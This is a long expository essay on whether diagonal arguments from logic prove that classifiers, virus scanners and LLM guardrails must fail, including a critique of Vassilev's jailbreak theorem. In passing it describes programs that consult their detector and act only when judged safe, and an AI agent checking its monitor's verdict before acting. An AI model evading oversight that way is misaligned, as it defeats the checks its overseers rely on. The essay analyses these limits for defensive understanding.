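1. Suppose the system proves such statements for arbitrarily large n. For any number k, write a program that lists the system's theorems until it finds one stating that some string has complexity greater than k, and then outputs that string.
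2. The system is sound, so the string really does have complexity greater than k.
3. The program consists of a fixed part, c bits long, and the number k, which takes about log₂ k bits to write down. The string therefore has complexity of at most about c + log₂ k.
4. When k is large enough, k is greater than c + log₂ k, which is a contradiction.

If the fixed part takes 5,000 bits, for example, setting k to 6,000 adds only 13 bits. A program of 5,013 bits would then output a string that no program of 6,000 bits or fewer can output.

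*On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* (2016) states the theorem for systems that need only be consistent and include basic arithmetic. It also shows that a program can calculate a valid limit from a description of the system, but no program can do this for every such system and also name a string above the limit.

Shen estimates that the limit is at most about 100,000 bits for the usual systems. If you toss a coin a million times, the string of results almost certainly has complexity greater than 100,000 bits, but neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove it.

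### The argument these theorems share

Yanofsky, in *A Universal Approach to Self-Referential Paradoxes, Incompleteness and Fixed Points*, shows that one argument, which F. William Lawvere described in 1969, lies behind many results of this kind. Take a square table with the same list of items along the top and down the side. Let f(s, t) be the entry in row s and column t, and let α be a rule that changes every possible entry, such as swapping 0 and 1. Now form a new row by changing each entry on the diagonal:

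g(t) = α(f(t, t)).

No row of the table can equal g. If row r equaled g, its entry in column r would satisfy f(r, r) = α(f(r, r)), but α changes every entry.

To prove Turing's theorem, let the items be all programs, and let f(s, t) record whether program s halts when its input is the text of program t. If some program could calculate every entry, another program could look up the diagonal entry for its input and do the opposite, looping forever if the entry is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". This new program is one of the items, so it has a row in the table, but its row would have to differ from every row in the table, including itself. Therefore no program can calculate every entry.

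Gödel's proof uses the same argument in reverse. Formulas replace programs, and the table does contain the new row. There must therefore be a sentence G that is equivalent to the claim that G has no proof.

Yanofsky proves the result about tables for any set of items, even a finite one, so it applies to pictures. Suppose three classifiers each label the same three pictures "cat" or "dog". Reversing the labels on the diagonal of their table gives a labelling that differs from all three classifiers. This is unsurprising, since there are eight ways to label three pictures. It doesn't show that any classifier is wrong, because nothing requires the reversed labels to be correct. Turing's argument, by contrast, leads to a contradiction because the reversed diagonal must also belong to a program on the list.

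### A program that its classifier gets wrong

The diagonal argument does produce a misclassified input near an ordinary one when the inputs are programs. Let D be any program that always halts and labels other programs "prints 0" or "never prints 0", according to whether they ever print a zero. Let P be a program that never prints 0. An adversary can change P into a new program Q by adding a routine that does the following:

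1. Obtain the full source code of Q.
2. Run D on that code.
3. If D answers "never prints 0", print 0. If D answers "prints 0", run P as usual.

| D's answer about Q | What Q does | True label of Q |
|---|---|---|
| "Never prints 0" | Prints 0 | "Prints 0" |
| "Prints 0" | Runs P, which never prints 0 | "Never prints 0" |

D is wrong about Q in both cases. Adding Q to a list of exceptions doesn't solve the problem, because D with the exception is a new program, and the adversary can build another Q to defeat it.

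Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that a program can obtain its own source code. One method is to store most of the program once, as text, and then run that text as code. The full source is the stored text plus a short fixed wrapper, so the program can reconstruct it. In Q, the stored text contains P, D and a few instructions, so Q is longer than P by about the length of D. If P takes up 100 megabytes and D takes up one, Q is about 1% longer than P.

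If D labels P correctly and the perturbation budget allows this many added characters, Q is an adversarial example under the error-region definition, which compares D's answer for Q with the true label of Q. Under the other two definitions, whether Q counts as adversarial depends on D's answer. If D answers "never prints 0", its prediction hasn't changed and still matches the true label of P, so Q isn't adversarial under either definition. D's answer is still wrong, because the insertion has turned a program that never prints 0 into one that does.

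The error-region definition normally exempts a perfect classifier, but none exists here among programs that always halt, so the result covers every D.

The proof requires D to answer either "prints 0" or "never prints 0". If D could answer "unknown", it wouldn't be wrong about Q. D can also be designed to make only one kind of mistake. For example, it could answer "prints 0" unless it can verify that a program never does. It would then never miss a program that prints 0, but it would raise false alarms, including one about Q.

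### Cohen's proof about computer viruses

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs. Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, applied the same reasoning to virus detection. He described a program that runs a proposed detector on itself and infects other programs only if the detector labels it "not a virus". If the detector labels it a virus, it infects nothing, so it isn't one. Cohen concluded that no program can precisely separate viruses from all other programs by examining their code.

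He built this program by modifying a working virus rather than a harmless program, and he didn't measure the size of the change. His virus calls the detector instead of containing a copy of it, so if the detector is already installed on the target computer, the added code can be a few lines long, however large the detector is.

Cohen argues that monitoring what programs do doesn't avoid the problem. A compiler, which translates source code into a working program, counts as a virus by his definition when it compiles a new version of itself. Whether it does so depends on its input, so a detector would have to examine that input, which leads back to the original problem.

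The result doesn't make any particular virus undetectable. One of Cohen's example viruses marks infected files with 1234567 on the first line, so a scanner can look for that number. An attacker who knows about the scanner can change the mark to 123456. *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection* (Evans, 2017) argues that impossibility doesn't make the task hopeless, and that researchers should redefine the problem and look for methods that work well in practice.

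### Do photographs meet the conditions?

The proof about D and Q relies on four conditions, which programs can meet but photographs don't:

| Condition | Programs | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| An input can contain the classifier and run it | Yes | No, because nothing runs a photograph |
| The true label depends on the classifier's answer | Yes, if the program acts on the answer | No, because a cat stays a cat whatever the network answers |
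| Inputs can be of any length | Yes, in theory | No, because the network takes a fixed number of pixels |
| The budget covers the insertion | Yes, if it allows an insertion about as long as D | No, because a typical network is much larger than the picture |

At one byte per pixel value, a 224 × 224 colour image takes up 150,528 bytes. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, has about 25.6 million weights, which take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes each. That is about 680 times the size of the image. An adversary with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 can choose from at most nine levels for each pixel value, so it can hide at most about 60 kilobytes of data in the image.

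A photograph of a cat could carry a complete copy of a small enough classifier in its pixels, so size isn't the most important obstacle. But the photograph would still show a cat whatever the classifier answered, so the classifier could label it correctly.

The contradiction comes from making the true label depend on the classifier's answer. If we define the true label of every input as the opposite of that answer, every classifier is wrong about every input. The proof takes one line and needs neither arithmetic nor programs that read their own code, but nobody would accept this as a reasonable definition of a true label. The proof about Q is more interesting because "prints 0" is an ordinary property whose definition doesn't involve D. Q's label depends on D's answer only because Q runs D.

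### Why a finite set of inputs is always decidable

A classification task could be to determine whether the computer code shown in a photograph ever prints 0. Some of the inputs would then represent programs, and their true labels could depend on a classifier's answer. Like verification, the task would still be decidable because the number of possible images is finite.

There are about 10³⁶²⁵⁰⁸ possible colour images of 224 × 224 pixels. Because this number is finite, a program can compute any labelling of them by looking up each image's label in a table. Nobody could build such a table, but decidability requires only that a correct program exists, not that anyone knows which one it is.

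Part of the confusion comes from the word "undecidable", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes has two meanings. A statement is undecidable in a formal system if the system can neither prove nor disprove it. A problem is undecidable if no program can answer every question in an infinite set. In the second sense, no single image or finite collection of images can be undecidable.

The same applies to programs if we limit their length. Let m be the number of programs of at most N bits that ever print 0. A perfect classifier can store m, run all programs up to that length in parallel and wait until m of them have printed 0. None of the others ever will. The classifier always halts, though it could take an unimaginably long time, and it needs only about N bits to store m, plus a fixed amount of code.

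This doesn't contradict the proof about Q. Q must contain the classifier it defeats, so here Q would be longer than N bits and wouldn't be an allowed input. If a perfect classifier were much shorter than N bits, Q would fit and the classifier would be wrong about it. When input length is limited, the diagonal argument therefore shows only that a perfect classifier can't be much shorter than the longest allowed input.

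If every file of 150,528 bytes were a program, a perfect classifier would need about 150 kilobytes. A typical image network is hundreds of times larger, so this argument wouldn't rule out a perfect classifier that large.

A time limit has a similar effect. Whether a program prints 0 within a million steps is decidable, because a classifier can run it for a million steps and see. Q can't defeat this classifier by running it, because Q would use up its million steps before getting an answer.

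### Unprovable does not mean misclassified

A formal system gives no answer about a sentence it can neither prove nor disprove, which is different from misclassifying it. To turn the system into a classifier, we have to add a rule for sentences that have no proof. For example, a program could search for a proof for an hour and answer "false" if it finds none. It would be wrong about Gödel's sentence G and about every true sentence whose proof takes longer than an hour to find. A program that answers "true" to every sentence would be right about G, so G's being unprovable doesn't determine whether a classifier gets it wrong.

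Chaitin's theorem gives a more extreme example. Suppose a classifier has to decide whether a random million-bit string has complexity greater than 100,000. A classifier that always answers "yes" has an error rate below 2⁻⁸⁹⁹⁹⁹⁹, because fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰¹ programs are at most 100,000 bits long, and each outputs at most one string.

This classifier is also robust. Suppose an adversary may flip up to 300,000 of the million bits. Each string that the classifier gets wrong is within that distance of fewer than 2⁸⁸¹³⁰⁰ strings, so fewer than 2⁹⁸¹³⁰² of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ strings are that close to an error. The robust risk, by the error-region definition, is therefore less than 2⁻¹⁸⁶⁹⁸. Yet if Shen's estimate of the limit is right, neither formal arithmetic nor set theory can prove even one of the classifier's correct answers.

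Running an image network on an altered picture is a finite calculation, so any formal system that includes basic arithmetic can prove which label the picture gets.

### When a prediction changes the outcome

Some predictions affect what they predict. Suppose an app forecasts each morning whether a road will be jammed. Drivers crowd onto the road and jam it if the app predicts it will be clear, but stay away and leave it clear if the app predicts a jam. Every yes-or-no forecast is therefore wrong, however good the app's data.

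The true label here depends on the prediction because drivers hear the app's forecast and react to it. The road doesn't contain or run the app, so input length limits don't matter and there is no long insertion to hide.

If an outcome depends on the forecast, every possible forecast is wrong only when the outcome *reverses* it. A warning that a bank will fail, for example, may come true because it leads customers to withdraw their money. With two labels, the outcome can be related to the forecast in four ways: it can always be "yes", always be "no", match the forecast or reverse it. In each case except reversal, at least one forecast is correct. Yanofsky's version of the diagonal argument similarly requires the rule α to change every possible entry.

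Even if a yes-or-no forecast would make itself wrong, a forecast given as a probability may be correct. Suppose that when the app announces a probability p of a jam, the actual probability becomes 0.9 − 0.6p. Announcing 0.5625 makes the actual probability 0.5625, so the forecast is correct. At least one such value always exists if the actual probability changes smoothly with the announced one. But the app still can't give a yes-or-no answer that is right every day.

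The traffic forecast fails without any small change to an input, so the failure isn't an adversarial example. An adversarial example requires an adversary who can turn an ordinary input into one that does the opposite of what the classifier predicts. This is possible with software, because a few added lines can make a harmless program run a virus scanner on itself and do damage only if the scanner labels it safe. Similarly, an AI agent that can query the system monitoring it could check the result before choosing how to act.

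The diagonal argument doesn't show that every spam filter must make errors, even though spammers test their messages against filters. An unwanted advertisement is still spam after a filter lets it through, so its true label doesn't depend on the filter's answer.

A program can contradict a detector's verdict only if it can determine that verdict in advance. A defender can therefore keep the detector away from attackers or make its verdict depend on a secret setting that the program can't read. Cohen suggested a similar defense in 1987, in which the detection threshold changes over time so that attackers can't easily work it out.

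## Do the published Gödel-style proofs show that adversarial inputs are unavoidable?

The published Gödel-style proofs do not show that adversarial inputs are unavoidable. The two papers that most directly claim to show this rely on correct theorems of logic, but neither shows that a classifier must mislabel an input close to an ordinary one. *Gödel's Sentence Is An Adversarial Example But Unsolvable* (Qi and Han, 2020) shows that two different rules can fit the same labelled data. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) shows that some facts about the lengths of computer programs have no proof.

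### Data that fit two rules

Qi and Han observe that a machine learns from labels only which examples belong together. Labelling photographs 0 and 1 would give it the same information as labelling them "cat" and "dog". They call any rule that labels every possible input an "explanation", and they call an explanation "natural" if it fits the way people understand the world. Newtonian mechanics and special relativity, for example, are both natural explanations of what people had observed on Earth before 1887. Qi and Han define an adversarial example as an input on which two natural explanations disagree, even though both fit all the labelled data.

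Their first example uses formulas that combine statements such as p and q with "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→). The data set has two classes, T and C, with millions of formulas in each. Every formula in class T is true whatever p and q are, such as p → (q → p). Every formula in class C is false whatever p and q are. The question is where to put Peirce's law:

((p → q) → p) → p.

One natural rule is that class T contains the formulas that are always true. Peirce's law belongs in T by this rule. If p is true, the whole formula is true because its conclusion is p. If p is false, then p → q is true, so (p → q) → p is false, and an implication with a false premise is true.

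Another natural rule is that class T contains the formulas provable in H_X, a formal system with four axioms. This rule fits the data just as well, but it puts Peirce's law in class C, because Peirce's law has no proof in H_X. Like Qi and Han, we can show this with three truth values, 0, 1 and 2. Let a → b be 2 when a ≤ b, and b otherwise. Let ¬a be 2 when a is 0, and 0 otherwise. The four axioms then always have the value 2, and the rules of inference preserve this, so every provable formula always has the value 2. But when p = 1 and q = 0, p → q is 0, (p → q) → p is 2, and Peirce's law is 1, so it is not provable.

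Qi and Han quote the usual definition of an adversarial example from Shafahi and colleagues but drop the perturbation budget, because networks also misclassify unaltered photographs. Their definition doesn't mention a classifier either, so Peirce's law would still count as an adversarial example of the data set even though a program that checks truth tables would follow the "always true" rule perfectly.

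The result therefore concerns ambiguous labels, which are a real problem. Qi and Han cite work on an image network whose most important cue for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. If jerseys and balls nearly always appear together in the training images, a rule based on either one fits those images.

More data can settle such a case, since adding Peirce's law to class T rules out "provable in H_X". For these formulas the fix is permanent, because H_X with Peirce's law as a fifth axiom proves every formula that is always true.

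### Adding Gödel's sentence to the data

Qi and Han argue that no such repair works for statements about whole numbers. They start with some sentences labelled "true" or "false" and assume that a consistent formal system F proves exactly the ones labelled "true". F has a Gödel sentence, which is true but has no proof in F, so the rules "true" and "provable in F" give it different labels.

Suppose we add this sentence to the data with the label "true", much as adversarial training adds attacked images. The rule "provable in F" no longer fits the data. But we can also add the sentence to F as an axiom, which gives a new system F′, and the rule "provable in F′" does fit. F′ has its own Gödel sentence, so however often we repeat this, some sentence is still true but not provable in the latest system.

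The logic is correct, but the competing rule changes at every step. Even without Gödel's theorem, we know that any finite data set fits many rules. The numbers 2, 4, 6 could continue with 8 or with anything else. Gödel's theorem adds that one of these rules always has the form "provable in some system". Qi and Han's definition requires that rule to be natural, but after a thousand rounds it is "provable in F plus these thousand extra sentences", which hardly anyone would consider a natural reading of the data.

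The argument also doesn't show that any classifier makes a mistake, since a classifier that labels each Gödel sentence "true" is right. A stronger argument shows that any program D that labels every sentence about whole numbers "true" or "false" gets at least one wrong. Let S be a true sentence. Gödel's method lets us write a sentence equivalent to "S is true, and D labels this sentence 'false'". If D labels it "false", it is true, and if D labels it "true", it is false.

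This is the arithmetic version of the program that runs its own classifier and does the opposite. If D labels S correctly and the budget allows the insertion, the new sentence is also an adversarial example under the error-region definition. Neither the sentence nor the program has a counterpart among photographs.

Qi and Han's final theorem is that no program can confirm every case in which a learning algorithm has found the intended rule. The learner in their proof is given an empty dataset and always outputs the same program. Checking it therefore amounts to confirming that two arbitrary programs always behave alike, which no program can do in general. The limit does not apply to classifiers for images of a fixed size, because they have only finitely many possible inputs. A learner may also have found the right rule even if nobody can confirm it.

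### Vassilev's theorem about guardrails

Vassilev works at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He posted his paper as a preprint in December 2025, and *IEEE Security & Privacy* published it in May 2026. It concerns guardrails, the rules and filters meant to stop a language model from answering prohibited requests. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past them. The paper sets no perturbation budget, so even a successful proof would show only that some jailbreak exists, not that one exists close to an ordinary prompt.

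Vassilev writes Π for a policy and Γ for the set of prompts that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". A checker is a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof, and accepts only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. His Theorem 2 states that for every checker, some truth about Γ has no proof that the checker accepts. The argument runs as follows:

1. Γ is infinite, because anyone can make a blocked prompt longer by adding harmless text.
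2. For a prompt x in Γ and a number n, consider the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n". Only finitely many algorithms have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true for infinitely many prompts in Γ.
3. Write an algorithm that searches through all prompts in Γ and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then outputs x. It consists of a fixed part and the number n, so for large n it is shorter than n, and any output would make the proved statement false. The search therefore never succeeds, and the true statements in step 2 have no proof.

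This is Chaitin's theorem about Kolmogorov complexity, applied to blocked prompts. Step 3 assumes that a program can list the members of Γ, which Vassilev doesn't establish. Searching through all strings instead avoids the assumption, so Theorem 2 is true. Vassilev concludes from it that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy.

### Does an unprovable fact let a prompt through?

Nobody seems to have published a critique of this proof, so the objections below are arguments for the reader to check, not established findings.

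Suppose a policy blocks every prompt that begins with the letter A. A filter can enforce this perfectly by checking the first letter. Γ is infinite, so Theorem 2 applies, and for large n no checker can prove that any blocked prompt has a complexity greater than n. The filter still blocks them all, because it doesn't depend on a prompt's complexity. Vassilev's conclusion is therefore false for this policy, although every condition of his theorem holds.

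The proof doesn't depend on what the policy prohibits, even if he has in mind policies about meaning, such as a ban on instructions for making bombs. The same steps would work for a policy that blocks questions about gardening.

Before the proof, Vassilev gives "x is a prompt the policy deems unacceptable" as another example of a truth that a checker might verify. If the theorem showed that some unacceptable prompts cannot be proven unacceptable, it would at least concern the right question. The proof instead uses a statement about the length of algorithms, and the paper gives no argument that connects this statement to whether a prompt is unacceptable.

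Such an argument would also need to explain why a filter must allow every prompt it can't prove unacceptable. A filter could instead block every prompt it can't prove acceptable. Like a constant classifier, a filter that blocks everything is useless, but no prompt can defeat it. A theorem that no guardrail is robust therefore has to require the system to answer some prompts, and Vassilev's theorem doesn't.

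Another problem is that every prompt in the proof comes from Γ, the set that the policy blocks, so none of them gets through. Γ could be read more charitably as the set of prompts that a system *ought* to block, whether or not its filter catches them. The proof would then have to compare Γ with the filter's decisions, but those decisions never appear in it.

### When prompts have a maximum length

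Real language models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, called the context window. Vassilev notes that nobody could test every prompt that fits in a modern window, but we can often prove that a filter follows a rule without testing every prompt, as with the filter that reads one letter.

Vassilev's Theorem 3 repeats the claim for limited prompts, and its proof considers two cases. In one, each blocked prompt is the output of some algorithm of length n or less, so the statement "every algorithm that outputs x is of length > n" is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker accepts no proof of the statement. But the theorem requires a *true* statement that has no proof, and a checker that rejects a false statement is working correctly.

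In the remaining case, the statement is true for some blocked prompt, and Vassilev reuses the earlier search algorithm. He argues that as n grows, the algorithm becomes much shorter than n. But n can't keep growing in this case if prompt length is limited. Any prompt has an algorithm that stores the prompt and prints it, so once n exceeds the length of the longest prompt by a small constant, the statement is false for every prompt. That is the earlier case, which proves nothing.

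The argument therefore works only if the search algorithm is shorter than roughly the longest prompt. The algorithm contains the checker, so the checker must be shorter too. Vassilev says the size of the fixed part is out of scope. Leaving it out does not affect Theorem 2, where n has no upper limit, but it matters a great deal in Theorem 3.

At about four characters per token, a context window of one million tokens holds roughly 4 megabytes of text. A filter that uses a language model with one billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 gigabytes, or 500 times as much. The argument proves nothing about a checker of that size, though it can work for a small one. If Shen's estimate for the usual formal systems is right, the limit on provable complexity is at most about 12.5 kilobytes, which leaves plenty of room for unprovable truths about 4-megabyte prompts.

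Theorem 3 is stated for every checker, but a checker slightly longer than the longest prompt can verify every truth of the kind the theorem's proof uses. Like the perfect classifier for programs of limited length, this checker stores a count. It stores how many programs within a length limit eventually halt, and runs all programs within that limit until that many have halted. It then has every output those programs will produce, so it can find the length of the shortest program that outputs each prompt.

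Vassilev also extends his theorems from prompts to truths in general. The extension is correct for prompts of unlimited length, because Chaitin's theorem already implies that no sound system can prove every truth. He adds that this doesn't prevent AI systems from proving things that people haven't.

### Other claims of incompleteness

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) credits Vassilev's paper as an inspiration and has a similar gap. Let x record one action of an AI system, including its input, its output and the policy. P(x) is the claim that the output obeys the policy, and K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x. Hasan proves that when n is large, no sound formal system can prove the combined statement "P(x) and K(x) > n". This again follows from Chaitin's theorem, because proving the combined statement would also prove that K(x) > n. Hasan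 concludes that no verifier can certify every action that obeys the policy, but that conclusion is about P(x) alone.

As a counterexample, suppose a policy requires a car to stay at least 10 metres behind the car ahead, and a record x includes a gap measurement of 12 metres along with millions of bits of sensor noise. A formal system may be unable to prove that x is complex, but comparing 12 with 10 proves that the car obeyed the policy. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each action. If the conclusion were right, this remedy would also fail for some compliant actions, because they would have no proof that a fixed checker could accept.

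Buono (2026) claims in *A Non-Formulable Theorem* that every coherent and sufficiently expressive finite system of rules misses some theorem, and applies this to security mechanisms, legal systems and economic models. The application depends on whether these systems are expressive enough in the required sense. Tarski's theory of the real numbers has a finite description and is complete, and a filter that only sorts prompts doesn't prove theorems at all.

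*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) relies partly on Rice's theorem, which rules out a single test that works for all programs. It can still be possible to prove that a particular program is safe. The paper's subtitle also refers to Trakhtenbrot's theorem, by which no program can decide for every logical formula whether some finite structure, of any size, satisfies it. This does not apply to structures of limited size, because a program can check them all.

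Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, argues that making machine learning safe is a logical contradiction. According to Yao, people use machine learning because they can't write down every rule, but teaching a rule takes examples from every context, which only someone who already knew the full rule could supply. Learning doesn't generally need such complete examples. The small digit network of Szegedy and colleagues classified more than 98% of test images correctly without being trained on every way to write a 7. Yao also argues that safe systems occupy zero volume in the space of possible systems. That doesn't make them impossible to build, just as a straight line has zero area in a plane but can still be drawn.

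Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use these ideas more carefully in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*. They call a system accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. They prove that if a system is accurate and people assume it is, then a person can easily solve some problems, with proof, that the system cannot solve.

A self-referential program shows how this can happen. The program runs the system to predict whether the program itself will halt, then does the opposite of any answer it gets. If the system abstains, the program halts. An accurate system has to abstain, so anyone who assumes that it is accurate can prove that the program halts. The system can't give that answer without making it false. The argument forces the system to abstain here but doesn't force it to give a wrong label.

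By contrast, *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) mentions Gödel only as a historical analogy and states that its results don't follow from his.

### What undecidability does show about filters

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) make a better argument against perfect filters in *LLM Censorship*. They consider a company that wants to stop its language model from producing malware. The filter has to judge code by what it does, and Rice's theorem rules out a filter that judges this correctly for every program. They acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, which have limited inputs and memory.

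Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, works out which errors are unavoidable when a gatekeeper decides which programs written by an AI assistant may run. A program must never perform a certain forbidden operation. One example program searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, so certifying it amounts to proving the conjecture.

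Given unlimited time, a gatekeeper can identify every unsafe program by running it until it breaks the rule. But no sound set of rules can certify every safe program:

1. Take any rulebook that certifies only safe programs, and let n be the length of its verifier in bits.
2. Write a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety under this rulebook, and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one.
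3. If the rulebook certified this program, the program would be unsafe. A sound rulebook therefore never certifies it.
4. The search goes on forever, so the program never performs the forbidden operation. It is safe, but the rulebook omits it.

The omitted program is about n bits long. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple certifiers of 64 to 409 characters, and each program was less than 1,000 characters longer than its certifier.

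A gatekeeper that runs only programs certified as safe never lets an unsafe one through, but it must refuse some safe ones. This error is the opposite of a jailbreak, which gets something harmful through. Pérez-Acle gives a working example, the verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel. The verifier admits only programs it can prove safe. The defensible version of Vassilev's conclusion is therefore that any filter judging what arbitrary programs do must sometimes allow something harmful, refuse something harmless or fail to answer.

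Other policies are harder to check. For example, a policy might require a program to publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives. If one run has published a number and the other hasn't, the other may still publish it later. No general procedure can confirm every violation of this policy, nor can one confirm every case of compliance.

A time limit makes such questions decidable, but a checker can't always do much better than running each program until the limit. For any checker that is always right, some short program takes nearly the full time limit to check. That program runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it is wrong. Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs written to defeat them, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps, and only the checker that ran each program for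 the full time was right.

Ordinary programs were much easier to check. About 1.6% of 2.2 million random programs were unsafe, and a 128-step test caught all of them. An 8-step test missed up to 30% of the unsafe ones, depending on the programs' length. The failures that no fixed test can avoid come from programs written to delay their harm or defeat the checker.

These results matter for systems that write and run code, but many prohibited requests don't involve running a program. Whether a user is asking for instructions to make a weapon doesn't depend on whether some search ever ends. For prompt filters in general, Ball and colleagues' result comes closer to Vassilev's conclusion, but it relies on cryptographic assumptions and holds only for some models.

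### NIST's advice

In a press release of June 9, 2026, NIST presented Vassilev's conclusion as a mathematical proof. It compared guardrails to the axioms of a formal system and said that some prompt will always make an AI system disregard its rules. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeated this without examining the proof, as did a learning page from the Royal Australian Air Force. The preprint's abstract describes the work as an extension of Gödel's theorem, but the journal abstract doesn't mention Gödel.

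Gödel's theorem concerns missing proofs in theories that have no contradictions, but in the press release, Vassilev describes adding statements to a theory to fix contradictions and then finding new ones. The comparison with guardrails also has an important flaw, because a formal system becomes inconsistent if we add every sentence as an axiom, while a filter can block every prompt without contradicting itself.

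Vassilev advises organisations to employ teams that search constantly for new jailbreaks, to update their guardrails whenever they find one, and to prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make new attacks too expensive for attackers.

This advice doesn't depend on the theorem. Attackers have repeatedly broken published defences, and Vassilev's preprint cites research in which prompt-based attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time. Help Net Security reports that, according to a Stanford laboratory, fine-tuning attacks bypassed the guardrails of one Claude model in 72% of cases and of GPT-4o in 57%. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so those figures are weaker evidence about prompt-based attacks.

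Tests of this kind also give evidence of how much effort an attack takes, which an existence proof can't do. Even if some prompt is certain to defeat a system, an attacker might find it in an hour, or the search might take longer than the age of the universe.

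## Which limits of computability have been proved for learning?

Mathematicians have proved that there are accurate networks that no algorithm can find, that some robust learning tasks can't be solved by any program, and that the standard axioms of mathematics can neither prove nor disprove that certain tasks are learnable. Only one of these theorems produces adversarial examples, and the changes it allows aren't small in any ordinary sense.

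### Networks that no algorithm can find

An MRI scanner takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, so software has to fill in the rest. The measurements are y = Ax + e, where x is the image, e is noise and A is a matrix that describes the scanner. Many images fit the same measurements. One standard method chooses a fitting image with a small sum of absolute values, which favours images built from few components.

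Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2022), in *The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks*, asked whether an algorithm can train a network to solve such problems. The algorithm receives only approximations of the training data, because entries of A such as cosines can have endless decimals. It can request approximations within 2⁻ⁿ for any n, but it must eventually stop and output a network.

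A small example shows why this can fail. Suppose the task is to minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ = 1. The answer is (1/a₁, 0) if a₁ is larger and (0, 1/a₂) if a₂ is larger. If they are equal, both answers are right, and so is any weighted average of them. Suppose every approximation of a₁ and a₂ that the algorithm receives is exactly 1. It has to stop at some precision, when either number could still be slightly larger, so the right answer could be close to either (1, 0) or (0, 1). These points are 1.41 apart, so no single answer is within 0.7 of both.

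Randomizing the algorithm doesn't solve the problem. The algorithm sees the same data in both cases, and no answer is right in both, so in at least one case it succeeds with probability at most 1/2.

A good network exists in either case, but the algorithm can't determine which network is right. If a₁ is larger, for example, the network that maps a measurement y to (y/a₁, 0) is both accurate and stable.

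Colbrook and colleagues prove that for every whole number K above 2, there is a class of well-behaved reconstruction problems with three properties:

- No algorithm can always produce a network accurate to K digits, meaning an error of at most 10⁻ᴷ. A randomised algorithm can't guarantee this with a probability above 1/2 either.
- Some algorithm reaches K − 1 digits, but there is no limit on how much training data it may need.
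- Some algorithm reaches K − 2 digits from a fixed amount of training data.

"Training data" here includes finer approximations to the same examples. In the small example, if a₁ and a₂ were never exactly equal, an algorithm could keep requesting finer approximations until it could tell which was larger, but this could take arbitrarily long. If an error of 0.75 were acceptable, the algorithm could output (0.5, 0.5) immediately.

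They also trained two kinds of network on 8,000 examples with 20 unknowns and 19 measurements. In the class for K = 3, the errors were about 0.0030 and 0.0026, so both networks were accurate to two digits but not three. Raising the precision of the data from 2⁻¹⁰ to 2⁻³⁰ made no difference. In the class for K = 1, the errors were 0.30 and 0.26, whereas errors as small as those for K = 3 might not matter in practice.

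### The link to Turing and Smale

Colbrook and colleagues present their theorem as a contribution to the 18th problem on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list for the 21st century. According to *What do AI algorithms actually learn?* (2019), the problem is to find the limits of both artificial and human intelligence. This line of research uses models of computation with approximate inputs because Smale called for them.

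The University of Cambridge press release *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* compares the result to the paradoxes of Gödel and Turing. The conclusions are similar, but the example with a₁ and a₂ doesn't involve self-reference, as Turing's proof does. The algorithm fails because it lacks information that more computing power can't supply, so the theorem holds even for machines that can solve the halting problem.

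This is a result of the second kind, in which a good network exists but no learner can find it. It doesn't show that a misclassified input exists near a typical one, because the network outputs an image rather than a label, and the error occurs on unaltered measurements.

A simpler argument in the same paper does concern small changes. If two very different images produce measurements less than ε apart, any method that reconstructs both accurately must be unstable, because a change smaller than ε can turn one set of measurements into the other. This resembles a classification task in which two classes lie within the perturbation budget of each other.

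Colbrook and colleagues also give conditions on A that rule out such pairs among images with few wavelet components, as most natural images approximately are. Under these conditions, an algorithm can build networks that are both stable and accurate. In one test, tiny changes to the measurements completely deformed the image from AUTOMAP, an existing network. The new networks stayed stable under changes at least as large.

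### Does the same limit apply to classification?

Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The Mathematics of Adversarial Attacks in AI*, prove a similar theorem for classifiers. For some tasks, a network of a given size that minimises the training loss exists, but no algorithm with approximate inputs can compute its scores on the training data with probability greater than 1/2. The correct scores are 0 and 1, and the guaranteed error in a score is at most 1/4. A score that is off by 1/4 still rounds to the correct label, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any input is misclassified.

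*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that no algorithm can compute the loss-minimising weights of a certain small network to arbitrary accuracy. It notes that an algorithm could still approximate the function the network computes, since very different weights can give nearly the same function.

*Computability of Classification and Deep Learning* (2024) finds that correctness guarantees are typically impossible when inputs vary continuously but can be possible when they are discrete. Rounding continuous inputs first doesn't fully solve the problem, because no algorithm can always round a real number correctly from approximations. If the number lies exactly halfway between two steps, the approximations never settle whether it is above, below or at the midpoint. But a stored photograph is already discrete, so an algorithm can read it exactly.

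### When the network's size is fixed

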